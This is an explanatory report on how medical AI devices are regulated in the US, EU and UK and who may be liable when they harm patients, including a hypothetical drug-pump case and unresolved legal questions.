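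Lawyers have questioned whether the FDA has the authority to do all this. Lenz thinks the agency could require the proposed tests before sale under existing law but may need new powers for some of the monitoring. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. U.S. states license doctors, and federal law bars the FDA from interfering with the practice of medicine. If software diagnoses patients and prescribes for them without a doctor, both the FDA and a state medical board could claim authority over it, or each could leave its regulation to the other.

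Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a specific regulatory framework for AI models that academic hospitals build for their own use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks neither the rules for commercial devices nor an absence of rules would suit these models. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed agreed.

Special legal treatment for models that hospitals build themselves has merit, since a hospital can test its model on the patients it will serve. But it is hard to decide when a model stops being local. TREWS, for example, began at Johns Hopkins, and a company later commercialised the technology. A workable law would have to end the special treatment once a model leaves the hospital that tested it.

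### Whether a generative device is already on sale

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. No announcement since then appears to have changed this.

Innolitics disagrees with the health department and counts UpDoc's product, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a device with a language-model function. It says the product talks with the patient, while the medical decision follows a fixed protocol. The two statements may differ only in what they count, because the health department may not consider a device generative if its language model never determines the treatment. The design is sensible in either case, because engineers can test the protocol exhaustively but can't test every conversation.

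Some generative products reach patients by other routes. The glucose sensor company Dexcom added generative wellness advice to its over-the-counter sensors in 2024 and said the feature needed no FDA submission. A pilot programme called TEMPO lets selected companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice. Many other companies stick to administrative tools while they wait for rules because, according to the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman, no one really wants to go first.

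### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies advisory software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, and it is Class III, the highest class, if the decision could lead to death. Closed-loop systems are also Class III when their own measurements largely determine the treatment. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in Class IIa or above before it is sold.

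The EU's AI Act adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to medical devices because the Act covers them through existing product law. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists by name, including triage of emergency patients, so a triage tool could have to comply by then.

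The AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply in their present form to most medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk rules would not apply to them directly. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A drug pump controlled by a simple PID formula would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even though it belongs to the strictest class under the device rules. This is reasonable because the pump's danger comes from the drug, not from machine learning.

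Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software by its intended purpose, under regulations from 2002 that have since been amended. Much software falls into the lowest class, in which manufacturers certify their own products, and the MHRA wants to move riskier software into higher classes. Stricter duties to report incidents took effect in June 2025. The agency runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test difficult products with regulators' help. In September 2025, it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare.

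### Who may be liable

Authorisation does not determine who pays when a patient is hurt. Suppose a nurse lowers the bed of a man recovering from heart surgery but not his pressure sensor, and the automatic pump gives him too much norepinephrine, causing a fatal bleed. In the United States, his family could make a claim against three parties.

| Party | What the family would argue | Likely defence |
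|---|---|---|
| Nurse or doctor | A careful clinician would have moved the sensor or noticed the rising dose | The monitor showed a normal pressure |
| Hospital | It is responsible for its employees, and it trained or staffed the unit badly | It followed the manufacturer's instructions |
| Manufacturer | The design was defective because the pump never compared the reading with an arm cuff, or the warnings were inadequate | The manual told staff to reposition the sensor |

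More than one party may be liable, and contracts between the hospital and the manufacturer may change who pays. In many states, the manufacturer can also argue in its defence that it adequately warned the clinician and so had no separate duty to warn the patient. That rule assumes that a clinician stands between the product and the patient and can act on the warning, which is a weak assumption for a pump that resets its rate every few seconds.

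A device's route to market also affects its maker's liability. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. The Court had decided in 1996 that devices cleared through the 510(k) process mostly lack this protection. Most AI devices took the 510(k) route, so their makers are more exposed to lawsuits than makers of devices that passed the strictest review, such as new heart valves.

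The person nearest the patient may still get most of the blame, because their actions are the easiest to see. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. If a hospital gives one nurse more alerts than she can check, recording her as the supervisor does little to protect patients and makes her easier to name in a lawsuit.

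European law is about to become more favourable to patients. A new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard for the patient to prove one. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects introduced by later updates. The family in the example would gain most from the disclosure rule, because the pump's logs would show what the pump measured and when it raised the dose.

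### What courts have not decided

No appeals court appears to have ruled on a case in which a machine-learning system chose a treatment and carried it out. The lawsuits over the TruDi navigation system could be early tests of how courts handle AI in surgery, but the parties may settle, or the rulings may depend on what the surgeon did.

It is unclear how AI changes the care the law expects of doctors. Today a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation can be negligent if a careful colleague would have rejected it. As systems improve, a patient may also argue that a doctor was negligent to overrule a system that was right 98% of the time. Doctors could then face a claim whether they follow the software or overrule it, and the safest course for them would be to follow it and record that they did, even when they have noticed something it missed.

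Courts also have to decide what counts as a defect in software that is designed to tolerate some errors. A sepsis model that misses 20% of cases may still be better than any alternative, so a single missed case is weak evidence of a defect. A patient might have to show that a different threshold or a better test would have prevented the error at a reasonable cost. American courts have disagreed about whether software sold without hardware is a product at all. If it isn't, a patient would usually have to prove that the company was careless, which is harder than proving that its product was defective.

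The FDA's proposed benchmark could complicate this further. Digital Health Insights notes that nobody knows how an "average clinician" standard would fit with liability for harm. A manufacturer might argue that a device met the standard of care because it matched the median clinician, even though half of all clinicians perform below the median without being negligent, and a doctor with a good average can still be liable for one careless mistake.

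The responsibility of the company that trained the underlying language model is the least certain. The company may never have intended the model for medical use, and its contract may forbid such use. Yet if the company changes the model and this causes a hospital's agent to misread doses, the harm comes from a change that neither the hospital nor the device maker made.
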